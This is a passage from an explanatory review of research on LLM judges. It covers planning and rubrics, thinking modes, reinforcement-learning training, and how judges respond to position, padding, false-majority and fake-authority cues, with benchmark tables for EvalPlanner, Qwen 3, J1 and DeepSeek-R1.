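One of the paper's examples illustrates the three parts. A short text describes The Phoenix, a child-friendly French pub by the river with a low customer rating and a price range above 30 dollars. The instruction asks for only the eatery's name and type, in a set format. Answer A gives both but adds the location and price range, while Answer B gives only the name and "pub".

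EvalPlanner's plan has three checks: whether the answer has the requested attributes, whether their values match the text, and whether anything is missing or unnecessary. The plan also includes a reference answer, with "French pub" as the type. When carrying out the plan, the judge notes that A contains two unrequested attributes, that both answers leave out "French", and that B adds nothing extra, then chooses B.

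A judge that rewards detail might well have picked A. Here the plan defined extra information as a fault before the judge compared the answers. The example also shows a risk. The reference value is arguably wrong, since "French" probably describes the food. The mistake did no harm because it counted against both answers equally, but if A had written "French pub", A would have gained an undeserved point from it.

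The formula describes how the researchers generated their first training plans, but the finished judge receives the instruction and both answers in one prompt, then writes the plan, execution and verdict in a single pass. The answers can therefore influence the plan, because the judge has only been trained to write plans that resemble those written without them. This matters most when the plan includes a solution to the problem, since GPT-4 copied errors from the answers in its prompt in the MT-Bench math test.

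### How the judge learns

EvalPlanner starts from Llama 3.1 70B or Llama 3.3 70B and needs no human verdicts. Saha and colleagues took about 17,600 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, and 4,100 math problems. The worse answer is a response to a slightly altered version of the instruction for WildChat, and a solution with the wrong final result for math problems.

For each instruction, the model writes 5 plans. It executes each plan 8 times, 4 in each order of the answers, which gives 40 traces. A trace counts as correct if it ends in the right verdict, whatever the quality of its reasoning.

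Training has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce one correct trace per instruction. In preference optimization, it learns from pairs of outputs, one marked as better, by making the better one more likely relative to the worse. The method here is direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss for a correct trace c and an incorrect trace r is

L = −log σ(β [log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − log(π(r)/π₀(r))]).

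Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from the start of the round, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how strongly changes from the frozen copy affect the loss. If three of four executions of a plan in one order are correct, they form three training pairs with the incorrect one. If all four are correct, the plan yields no pairs for that order.

The first round of DPO used about 5,000 instructions. The second used the other 17,000, with new traces from the improved model. The model apparently wrote these later plans as part of full traces, with both answers in view, which weakens the separation further. Accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench was 93.9% after the second round, compared with 92.5% when the researchers used all the data in a single round.

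Training on both orders of the answers directly reduces position bias. A judge that favors the first answer makes most of its errors when the better answer comes second, and DPO makes the reasoning traces behind those errors less likely. The same would happen with a judge that never wrote a plan.

DPO may also improve the plans less than the name EvalPlanner suggests. In the paper's definition of the training set, both traces in a pair contain the same plan. A trace's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of the plan and of everything after it, so the plan's term cancels when DPO subtracts one trace's log-probability from the other's. On this definition, DPO teaches the model to execute a given plan better and can change the plans only as a side effect. However, Saha and colleagues describe the pairs as differing in both plan and execution, so the printed definition may be incomplete.

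### Results, and what produces them

The table compares EvalPlanner with the Llama models it started from. All figures are percentage accuracy. Except on RewardBench, a verdict counts as correct only if it is right with the two responses in either order, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 | EvalPlanner from 3.1 | Llama 3.3 | EvalPlanner from 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
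| RewardBench | 84.0 | 93.9 | 85.4 | 93.8 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 68.9 | 81.7 | 77.5 | 81.1 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 63.3 | 81.1 | 64.8 | 84.3 |
| FollowBenchEval | 44.4 | 56.6 | 52.2 | 65.4 |
| JudgeBench | 50.3 | 50.9 | 48.6 | 56.6 |

RewardBench mixes chat, safety and reasoning tasks, and EvalPlanner's score of 93.9 was then the best for a judge that writes out its reasons. FollowBenchEval has 205 pairs in which one answer meets every constraint in the instruction and the other does not, so a checklist suits it well. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so their style offers few clues about which is better.

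RM-Bench comes closest to measuring a bias. The correct answer is the more polished one in its easy subset, and the wrong answer is in its hard subset. Llama 3.3 scored 12.7 points lower on the hard subset than on the easy one, whereas the EvalPlanner built on it scored 3.2 points higher, so style no longer pulled it toward the wrong answer. With Llama 3.1, the drop shrank from 5.6 points to 0.6. Two other trained judges, Self-Taught Evaluator and Skywork-Critic, dropped 3.5 and 3.2 points without a separate planning stage, so other kinds of training also seem to help.

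On JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, math and coding, the Llama 3.3 version gained 8 points overall and 14 in math, but lost 2 in coding. The Llama 3.1 version gained less than a point overall and lost almost 6 on knowledge questions, where a checklist does not supply facts that the judge lacks.

To find out which parts matter, Saha and colleagues trained smaller versions on 2,500 math problems and tested them on RewardBench.

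| Version of Llama 3.1 70B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 84.0 |
| Trained to give only a verdict | 86.2 |
| Trained on traces whose plan is a list of criteria | 83.9 |
| Trained on traces whose plan is a list of verification questions | 84.8 |
| Trained on traces with a free-form plan | 86.8 |
| Free-form plan, with preference optimization added | 90.5 |

Training the judge with plans that were lists of criteria, as in Branch-Solve-Merge, did not improve it. Free-form plans did better, perhaps because they can include reference answers as well as criteria. The plan for a geometry problem included a calculation of the missing angle, 76 degrees, and the plan for a coding task listed new inputs with their expected outputs.

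Even so, supervised training with free-form plans scored only 0.6 points above training on bare verdicts, while preference optimization added 3.7 points. There is no comparison with a judge given the same preference optimization but no plan, so we can't tell how much of the 3.7 points came from planning. Increasing the number of executions per plan from four to eight raised accuracy by 1.2 points, while going from three plans to five added 0.5. Both comparisons are rough, but they fit the idea that the judge mostly learned to execute plans.

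EvalPlanner's results are therefore mainly accuracy gains from a trained system. The paper does not report how often verdicts flipped when the answers swapped places, or whether padding an answer changed the verdict. It also does not include results for an untrained Llama with the planning prompt, which a developer who wants to change only the prompt would need.

### Planning prompts without training

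*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that test. It uses 1,147 difficult pairs selected from existing datasets. A pair could qualify because the worse answer looked better, either because it was at least 1.5 times as long, had superior formatting, or sounded more confident or professional. A pair could also qualify if its instruction was complex or if judges had made several reasoning errors on it.

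Experts then wrote two to ten yes-or-no checks for each instruction without seeing the answers. Each judge chose the better answer in each pair with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the instruction, and with the experts' rubric. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
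| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Planning helped every judge, but only DeepSeek gained a lot. It began well below chance, presumably because the worse answers often misled it, and planning brought it up to the level of the others. The five judges that started above 50% gained between 1.6 and 4.4 points. Some of these gains may come from reasoning in general rather than planning, since the judges without a rubric gave their verdicts with no written reasoning. Accuracy is not broken down by type of trap, so the gain on pairs with a misleading length or format could be larger or smaller than the overall gain.

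The benefit is even smaller or absent with newer judges. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.4's score on the same benchmark fell from 61.1% to 60.3% when it wrote its own rubric.

Judges were more than 20 points more accurate with the experts' rubrics than with their own, so a good plan can greatly improve accuracy, but the judges did not write good ones. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of five rubric-writing methods, the generated rubrics covered between 26% and 54% of the experts' checks, and more than half of the generated checks matched none of the experts'. Sampling more rubrics or asking the judge to revise them did not make them as good as the experts' rubrics.

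One user asked what the savings on 120,000 would be over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The experts' rubric required the answer to ask for the missing rate. The judge's rubric checked the arithmetic instead, so the judge preferred an answer that made up a rate of 3% to one that asked for the rate. The judge had written its rubric without seeing either answer, but the rubric still favored the one that looked complete.

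A good plan does not guarantee a good verdict either. One judge was given an expert's rubric that required a complete replacement for a piece of code. It wrote that answer B failed this requirement, then chose B for its better explanation. Branch-Solve-Merge limits the judge's freedom to do this by adding up the scores mechanically, whereas EvalPlanner leaves the final weighing to the model.

In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that plans written from the prompt alone can make a judge much less accurate. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o scored 55.6% without a rubric and 42.9% with a rubric it wrote itself. Their judge checks each answer separately against each criterion and prefers the one with the higher total. The score below 50% may therefore partly reflect ties, where the criteria were so general that both answers met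 the same number of them.

GPT-4o reached 66.8% accuracy when given eight sample answers to the question while writing the rubric. The samples came from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro and were separate from the two answers under comparison. A judge can thus base its rubric on typical good and bad answers without tailoring it to the pair. But rubrics based on samples don't reliably improve accuracy. With Llama 3.1 405B as judge, accuracy fell from 57.4% without a rubric to 56.0% with one.

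In the full method of Shen and colleagues, a model splits a criterion into narrower ones whenever more than two of the eight samples meet it. The method then discards criteria that overlap or that favor a weak model's answers over a strong one's, and gives less weight to criteria that tend to agree with each other. This raised GPT-4o to 73.3% and Llama to 64.8%.

Sun and colleagues instead learn a bank of criteria from about 36,600 pairs with known preferences. A model proposes criteria that separate the better answer from the worse, and training gives each one a weight, concentrating on pairs that the current bank gets wrong or barely right. For a new question, a small network picks six criteria from the bank using only the prompt. On RubricBench, this raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 59.0% with its own rubrics to 82.8%, close to the 83.1% it reached with the experts' rubrics. The result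 may somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the training pairs come from HelpSteer3, which is also a source for RubricBench. The researchers removed overlapping text, but the bank could still have learned that dataset's preferences.

### When criteria interfere with each other

Once a judge has a list of checks, it can apply them one at a time or all together. Branch-Solve-Merge uses separate calls, while EvalPlanner and most planning prompts use a single pass, which is cheaper. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that in a single pass, the verdict on one criterion can change depending on which other criteria are on the list, a problem the researchers call rubric interference.

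They measured it by keeping the answer and one criterion fixed while changing the rest of the list. They judged the criterion alone and within the full list, compared shorter lists with longer ones, shuffled the order, and added irrelevant criteria from other conversations. The judges were three Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 8B, each grading one answer at a time.

On medical conversations from HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 89% of criteria whether it judged them alone or in the full list. Each answer has up to ten criteria, and all verdicts matched for only 36% of answers. Random variation between runs does not explain the changes, because repeated runs with the same list agreed at least 98% of the time.

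Longer lists of criteria made the problem worse. On ResearchQA, where judges score answers to scientific questions from 0 to 4 on each criterion, Qwen3-32B's scores differed from those it gave when judging each criterion alone by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria and 0.36 with eight. In another dataset, Qwen3-14B judged an answer without citations on factuality alone, wrote that the underlying idea was accurate, and gave it 3 out of 5. With two other criteria on the list, it wrote that the answer offered no factual evidence and gave it a 2 for factuality.

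The proposed remedy, Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA), trains a judge to agree with its own isolated judgments:

1. The judge evaluates an answer against the whole list, and a program cuts the text into one passage per criterion.
2. A slowly updated copy of the judge reads each passage with only that criterion in its prompt and computes how likely each word would be.
3. Training moves the judge's own word probabilities, computed with the full list, toward those of the copy.

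A second term in the loss keeps the format and verdict lines stable. After this training, Qwen3-8B's verdicts matched completely for 59% of ResearchQA answers, up from 22%. Qwen3-32B also improved on ResearchQA, but its rate of complete matches on HealthBench stayed at 36%.

Making Qwen3-8B more consistent with SARA may have reduced its agreement with GPT-4.1. Before training, it agreed with GPT-4.1 on 77.3% of HealthBench criteria when it judged them together and 72.9% when it judged them alone. After training, it agreed on 73.1% when it judged them together. Seeing the other criteria may have given this small judge useful context, which the training then taught it to ignore. Larger judges agreed with GPT-4.1 about as often after training as before.

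The layout and wording of a rubric can matter too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found a position bias among a rubric's score options, so reordering them can change the result. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the text of a criterion predicts the judge's verdict even without the answer. Some of this predictability is harmless, since some requirements are harder to meet than others.

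Longer reasoning did not reduce interference. Qwen3-14B's joint and isolated verdicts matched completely for 22% of ResearchQA answers with thinking mode on and 23% with it off. SARA raised the figure to only 29% with thinking mode on, compared with 52% with it off. A thinking trace often moves back and forth between criteria, which makes it hard to tell which criterion a passage is about.

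## The same judge with and without thinking: the Qwen 3 comparison

Turning on thinking mode did not help Qwen3-14B judge each criterion separately, but it may still help a judge that only has to pick the better of two answers. Qwen 3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is useful for testing the effect of thinking because the same model can run with thinking on or off. In most other comparisons, the reasoning model also differs from the non-reasoning model in size, age and training data.

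*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen 3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on RewardBench, showing them each pair of responses in both orders. The benchmark's four categories are Chat, which contains ordinary conversation; Chat Hard, which consists mostly of LLMBar pairs; Safety, which tests whether a model should refuse a request; and Reasoning, which covers math and code.

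### Accuracy and compute

The researchers also tried to improve the non-thinking judge with methods that use less compute or are more familiar than thinking. They gave it up to seven labeled example pairs, a rubric, or a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or took a vote over its repeated verdicts. The table shows the 4B model's accuracy in percent and its compute relative to the plain non-thinking judge.

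| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| + vote | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 3.0 |
| + seven examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| + rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| + reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
| Thinking | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

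Thinking raised accuracy by 10.5 points and used 1.8 times the compute, while giving the judge seven examples raised it by 4.5 points and used about 8 times the compute. Almost all of the gain from thinking came from the Chat Hard and Reasoning categories. In Chat Hard, thinking corrected 22.5% of the verdicts and changed 4.0% from right to wrong. In Chat, both modes were right 93% of the time, so Jayarao and colleagues suggest using thinking mode only for difficult pairs.

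The compute figures somewhat understate how much thinking slows the judge in practice, because they count arithmetic operations rather than time. The thinking judge used about four to seven times as many operations on its output as the non-thinking judge. A model reads its prompt in parallel but writes one token at a time, so thinking probably slows the judge by more than a factor of 1.8. The examples may need less compute than the table suggests, because a server can process a fixed set of examples once and reuse the result. The figure for the reference answer excludes the compute Claude used to write it.

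Safety was the exception, where accuracy was 95.3% with the rubric and 87.7% with thinking. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the task, which depends on following a specific policy. But they wrote a separate rubric for each subset of the benchmark, and the safety rubrics state whether the right response is to refuse or to answer, which is most of what the judge has to work out. A developer who does not know in advance which requests are dangerous could not write such rubrics and should expect a smaller gain. With the rubric, the smallest model's safety accuracy fell from 47.8% to 44.0%. Jayarao and colleagues report no results for thinking and a rubric together.

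### Consistency under six kinds of bias

For the bias tests, Jayarao and colleagues changed one irrelevant feature at a time in 1,000 pairs, following the CALM approach. The table gives the share of the 4B judge's verdicts that stayed the same, averaged over the categories.

| Change | No thinking | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the answers | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| Claim that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6 | 91.8 |
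| Name an author, such as ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| Assign the author to a social group, such as refugees | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Add an irrelevant sentence | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| Pad the worse answer | 73.9 | 83.5 |

Thinking raised all six averages, but not the score in every category. When the prompt named an author, consistency on Chat Hard fell from 85.7% to 83.7%. On the position-bias test in Chat, where the judge was already accurate, 95.25% of verdicts stayed the same after the swap, with or without thinking.

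Some of the improvement is probably due to less random variation, but the paper does not report how often verdicts changed when the prompt stayed the same. The rate of changed verdicts after the irrelevant sentence, about an assistant who volunteers at an animal shelter, is a rough substitute. Without thinking, the judge changed 10.8% of its verdicts after this sentence and 13.5% after the claim about a majority, a difference of 2.6 points. With thinking, the difference was 2.0 points. On this estimate, thinking made the judge's verdicts more stable in general but barely reduced its tendency to follow a majority. The same subtraction for swapped answers gives 5.8 points without thinking and 2.5 with it, a clearer improvement.

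### Less bias, or fewer errors?

Higher consistency may also simply reflect higher accuracy. Every flipped pair contains one error, so if a is the judge's average accuracy over the two orders and f is the share of flipped pairs,

share wrong in both orders = (1 − a) − f/2.

This share cannot be negative, so f is at most 2(1 − a). A judge with 96% accuracy can flip on at most 8% of pairs, however biased it is on difficult pairs. The formula also separates flips from steady errors, where the judge picks the worse answer in both orders. The estimates below are approximate because they combine accuracy on the full benchmark with consistency on the sample.

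| Category and mode | Accuracy | Flipped | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, no thinking | 77.1 | 23.6 | 11.2 |
| Reasoning, thinking | 96.1 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Chat Hard, no thinking | 60.1 | 27.2 | 26.3 |
| Chat Hard, thinking | 78.8 | 20.0 | 11.2 |

With thinking, flips and steady errors both fell by more than 80% in Reasoning. In Chat Hard, steady errors fell by more than half, but flips fell by only about a quarter. If thinking worked mainly against position bias, flips should have fallen much faster than steady errors in both categories. The judge seems to have relied less on position mostly because it identified the better answer more often. Thinking should therefore help least on pairs of similar quality, where there is little difference to detect.

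Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interpret flips in much the same way in *J4R*. They found that judges, including those trained with reinforcement learning, become less consistent as the problems get harder, and they take this as a sign that the judges are guessing.

### Small models and trained thinking

Thinking raised average accuracy by about 10 points at all three sizes, but the 0.6B model stayed below 50% on Chat Hard and Safety, no better than guessing. Larger models may gain less than these small ones. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, compared thinking and non-thinking versions of two model families. The 8B models improved on every measure, but the larger ones gained little, and thinking sometimes seemed to amplify their biases.

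The result is also weak evidence about the effect of adding a CoT prompt to an ordinary model, because Qwen 3's thinking mode is a trained behavior. The non-thinking judge probably wrote some explanation too, since its output took 18% to 30% as much compute as reading the prompt, far more than a bare "A" or "B" would need. So the experiment probably compared short explanations with long, trained reasoning. This may be why thinking raised accuracy by almost 19 points on Chat Hard, while a CoT prompt had lowered GPT-4's accuracy on the adversarial LLMBar pairs.

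### Rewarding correct verdicts

Developers can also train a judge's reasoning on judging itself. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own outputs and a program rewards the good ones, so nobody has to supply examples of good reasoning. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in this way. The judge reasons about two answers and scores each from 1 to 10. The program then compares these scores with GPT-4's and adds up four rewards:

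- Format: 1 point for a well-formed output, and a penalty for a malformed one.
- Ranking: 2 points if the scores put the answers in the right order, and −1.5 otherwise.
- Closeness: 1 point if both scores match exactly, or 0.6 if the ranking is right and the scores are off by at most 2 in total.
- Confidence: 0.2 points if the ranking is right and the gap between the scores is at least as wide as GPT-4's.

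Suppose GPT-4 scored the two answers 4 and 8. A judge that scores them 3 and 8 earns 1 + 2 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 3.8 points, while one that scores them 8 and 4 earns 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several outputs for the same prompt and computes an advantage for each,

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

where r is the output's reward. It makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

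On PandaLM, a benchmark with human verdicts, the 7B judge reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 75.0, compared with 68.0 for the same base model after supervised fine-tuning. Adding a bonus for longer reasoning traces lowered the judge's score to 71.3, so more reasoning was not better in itself.

Chen and colleagues measured only position bias. Consistency rose from 77.1% to 84.5%, entirely because the judge chose the first slot twice on fewer pairs (5.4%, down from 13.0%). The share of pairs on which it chose the second slot twice stayed at about 10%, so the judge went from favoring the first answer by 3.0 points to favoring the second by 4.7 points. The reward doesn't address position directly, and it also rewards any bias in GPT-4's scores.

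*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) accounts for answer position in the reward. It uses the same 22,000 training pairs as EvalPlanner to compare three ways of training Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO. The figures are percentages on a set of answers to questions with checkable solutions.

| Judge | Average accuracy, one order | Right in both orders | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.4 | 30.2 | 44.1 |
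| Trained on one order per pair | 58.0 | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| Trained on both orders | 58.8 | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| Rewarded only if right in both orders | 58.3 | 43.9 | 28.7 |

Showing the judge both orders did not by itself reduce flips. Making the reward depend on both verdicts reduced them by 8 points, while average accuracy stayed about the same. Greater accuracy therefore can't explain this reduction in position bias, as it could for the Qwen 3 result. Of the pairs that stopped flipping, the judge got about three fifths right in both orders and the rest wrong in both.

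Scoring each answer in a separate call, so that neither had a position, was simpler and did almost as well. The untrained Llama ranked 42.9% of the pairs correctly this way and tied 25.1%; with training, the figures were 53.8% and 9.4%. Whitehouse and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked for a plan and then its execution, as in EvalPlanner. It performed about as well as a plain instruction to think.

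J4R links the two orders differently, by adding a second advantage computed over the outputs from both orders together. Suppose a judge always picks the first slot, and GRPO samples four outputs for each order of a pair. All four are right when the better answer comes first and wrong when it comes second. If each order is its own group, every output's reward equals its group's average, so the advantages are all zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. Across all eight outputs, the four wrong ones fall below the average, so training makes them less likely. Xu and colleagues also keep the ordinary advantage within each order, because training on the combined one alone can reduce accuracy.

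### Showing the judge biased examples

These methods address position bias, but not biases from padding, citations or claimed majorities. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* covers twelve biases with a benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, and a training method. For most style biases, a language model rewrites both answers in a pair so that the worse one gains the misleading feature and the better one loses it. A stronger model then discards pairs in which the rewriting changed which answer is better. The bias sensitivity rate is the share of the judge's originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the change.

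Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 10.2%, DeepSeek-R1 11.8% and o4-mini 12.3%, while Qwen2.5-7B had 26.9% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 35.2%. The paper attributes the difference to reasoning, but size and general ability may explain much of it, since Kimi K2, a large model without a trained thinking mode, had a rate of 12.4%. DeepSeek-R1 also abandoned 15% of its correct verdicts when told that a majority disagreed.

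For bias-aware training, GPT-4o writes extra wrong answers that contain a subtle error and a prominent bias feature, such as a confident tone or an impressive citation. Other examples add a false majority or change the layout. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, is first trained to imitate a small number of GPT-4o's reasoning traces and then trained with GRPO, using a reward for correct verdicts. A comparison judge gets the same training without the biased examples.

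| Judge | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, misleading cues added | Bias sensitivity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 |
| Trained without biased examples | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 |
| Bias-aware | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 |

Training the judge to reason toward correct verdicts lowered the rate by about 6 points, and the biased examples lowered it by another 10. But they also slightly reduced general performance, since the comparison judge scored 0.7 to 3.7 points higher on all four general benchmarks.

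Written reasoning was not essential to the effect. A judge first trained to imitate bare verdicts had a rate of 14.3% after the same GRPO stage, compared with 10.8% to 14.1% for judges first trained on reasoning traces from three different teachers. Training with the biased examples and a suitable loss also cut the rate of one of the models that output only a score from 33.3% to 12.2%, though on nine biases instead of twelve.

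The middle column of the table shows that the bias-aware judge was 5 points more accurate with misleading cues than without them. A judge that ignored the cues would have scored about the same on both. The published rates imply that adding cues corrected about 47% of the bias-aware judge's original errors, compared with about 26% for the judge trained without biased examples. The bias-aware judge appears to have learned that answers with these cues are usually worse, which was true in its training data. Outside the benchmark, a correct answer may also have a citation or neat formatting, and this judge might mark it down. Like CALM's padding test, JudgeBiasBench would not detect this, because its style and majority cues always favor the worse answer. Its position test also misses judges that prefer the second slot, because it starts with the better answer in the first slot and then swaps the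 two.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, designed their training to prevent this. They added a claim to multiple-choice questions that a majority favored one option. The claim pointed to the correct option half the time, so the model could not reliably find the answer by following or opposing the majority. The model received a bonus for resisting a false majority and a penalty for following one, but no bonus for agreeing with a correct one.

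Qwen3-4B, the same size of model that Jayarao and colleagues tested, needed this training even though it wrote reasoning traces. In one example, its trace correctly concluded that clocks on a fast spaceship appear to run slow, then mentioned that the prompt attributed the opposite answer to experts, and the model gave that answer. Training raised its accuracy under a false majority from 70.1% to 83.3%, and it still kept about 90% of its answers when the majority was right. When the researchers trained it only on false majorities, it resisted them slightly better but kept only 71% of its answers when the majority was right.

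The tests used two-option questions, so the method has yet to be tested on judging open-ended answers. Some of the resistance carried over to other cues in the prompt, such as appeals to authority and irrelevant details. Position bias did not improve. Accuracy fell from 47.7% to 40.9% when the correct option came second and stayed above 90% when it came first.

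## DeepSeek-R1 as a judge under misleading cues, and warnings against them

Qwen3-4B sometimes reasoned its way to the right answer and then abandoned it because the prompt claimed that experts disagreed. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) had earlier looked for the same weakness in DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The study compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same family, and Llama 3.3-70B with R1-70b, a version of that Llama model trained on R1's outputs. It also tested GPT-4o, but without a reasoning counterpart.

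### Four cues on eight datasets

Four of the datasets contain pairs of answers with a known preference: Emerton-DPO (mixed tasks), Orca-DPO (academic questions), Py-DPO (Python programs) and Truthy-DPO (factual accuracy). The other four contain exam questions in math, chemistry, history and psychology, each with ten options. Answering these questions is closer to taking an exam than to judging answers, so this format favors a strong problem solver like R1.

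Each dataset has 100 items, and the researchers changed the prompts in four ways:

- Majority: a sentence claims that 90% of people prefer the wrong answer.
- Authority: the wrong answer gains a citation to an invented source, or the prompt says that a famous professor chose it.
- Order: the right answer comes first or last.
- Distraction: an irrelevant sentence mentions one of the answers, such as "Answer B will go hiking this weekend".

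For each change, the researchers report accuracy before and after, and CALM's robustness rate. The study has no consistency rate to separate the effect of a cue from chance, and the results are noisy. V3's accuracy on unaltered Emerton pairs ranged from 54% to 70% across the four experiments, so differences of a few points mean little. The published sample prompt requires the judge to reply with a single letter, so the ordinary models probably wrote no reasoning, and the study can't show what a CoT prompt would have done for them.

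### False majorities

The table gives percentage accuracy on the preference datasets before and after the majority claim.

| Judge | Emerton | Orca | Py | Truthy | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76 → 65 | 72 → 65 | 79 → 72 | 65 → 61 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 75 → 19 | 67 → 35 | 85 → 55 | 68 → 40 | 36.5 |
| R1-70b | 73 → 29 | 70 → 35 | 65 → 53 | 62 → 42 | 27.8 |
| V3 | 70 → 25 | 78 → 42 | 75 → 45 | 62 → 43 | 32.5 |
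| R1 | 73 → 37 | 71 → 54 | 74 → 58 | 63 → 50 | 20.5 |

These drops are too large to be due to chance. On Emerton, R1 changed 38% of its verdicts and lost 36 points of accuracy, so almost every change was from the right answer to the one that a majority supposedly preferred.

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to majority claims and are no more robust than ordinary models. Their table doesn't support this for the matched pairs. R1 lost less accuracy than V3 on all four datasets, and R1-70b lost less than Llama 3.3 on three. The average losses are similar, at 24 points for reasoning models and 25 for ordinary models, only when the ordinary group includes GPT-4o. Reasoning seems to have helped somewhat, but GPT-4o was far more robust without it.

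One of R1's traces shows how a claim about popularity can enter its reasoning. Both answers said that Captain Corelli has a passion for music and romance. R1 wrote that they contained the same facts, but then treated the 90% figure as a sign that it was missing something. It wrongly chose the allegedly popular answer, reasoning that this answer gave more context. As with the judges that praised padding on MT-Bench, the explanation sounds reasonable but supports a biased verdict.

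On the exam questions, the same claim had little effect, and average accuracy fell by at most 4 points in any subject. In math, R1's accuracy fell from 92% to 82%, while V3's fell only from 56% to 54%. R1 was still far more accurate than V3 and kept more of its verdicts (82% against 76%). R1-70b kept fewer of its verdicts than Llama 3.3 in math and chemistry. The history and psychology results are unreliable because the published figures for both reasoning models are identical in the two subjects, probably because of a copying error.

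### Fake experts

On the preference datasets, adding an invented citation to the wrong answer often made judges more accurate. On Emerton, R1's accuracy rose from 68% to 81% and GPT-4o's from 66% to 80%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the citation prompts the model to check the answer more carefully. A simpler explanation is that judges reject the answer because it carries such a citation.

Later tests support the simpler explanation. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, the judge moved away from the cited answer in 89% of the cases where a fabricated citation changed its verdict. Lukassen and colleagues placed citations on either answer, using questions from the same kinds of preference datasets. They tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each answer without writing any text. The typical model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the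 worse answer and fell to 41% when it was on the better one. If the citation had made the models check more carefully, accuracy would have risen in both cases.

On the exam questions, the expert claim did real harm:

| Judge | Math | Chemistry | History | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53 → 43 | 53 → 38 | 74 → 75 | 80 → 78 |
| Llama 3.3 | 41 → 29 | 40 → 20 | 69 → 52 | 76 → 70 |
| R1-70b | 57 → 38 | 40 → 38 | 61 → 29 | 71 → 45 |
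| V3 | 60 → 33 | 51 → 20 | 67 → 49 | 78 → 66 |
| R1 | 94 → 91 | 91 → 78 | 69 → 52 | 82 → 70 |

R1 was much more robust than V3 in math and chemistry, where it could usually work out the answer. In history and psychology, it lost as much accuracy as V3. R1-70b lost more accuracy than Llama 3.3 in every subject except chemistry. So the claim that reasoning models are more robust on factual questions holds mainly for R1 on problems it can solve. This fits the Qwen 3 comparison, where thinking seemed to reduce bias mostly by helping the judge find the better answer.

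Wang and colleagues attribute the larger effect on exam questions to low confidence in technical material. But the cue also seems to differ between the two kinds of dataset. In their preference example, a book citation follows one answer. In their history example, the prompt attributes one answer to a renowned Harvard historian. R1's trace contains evidence against that answer, but R1 then chose it because of the historian. An expert's direct statement is a stronger cue than a citation, whatever the subject.

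### Order, distraction and "let me think"

With the second slot as target, the signed position-bias score from the first section equals a judge's accuracy when the better answer comes second minus its accuracy when the better answer comes first. A positive score means the judge favors the second slot. On Emerton, V3 was right 93% of the time with the better answer second and 39% with it first, a score of +0.54. R1 was right 85% of the time with the better answer second and 60% with it first, a score of +0.25. Over the four preference datasets, the average score was about +0.35 for V3 and +0.11 for R1.

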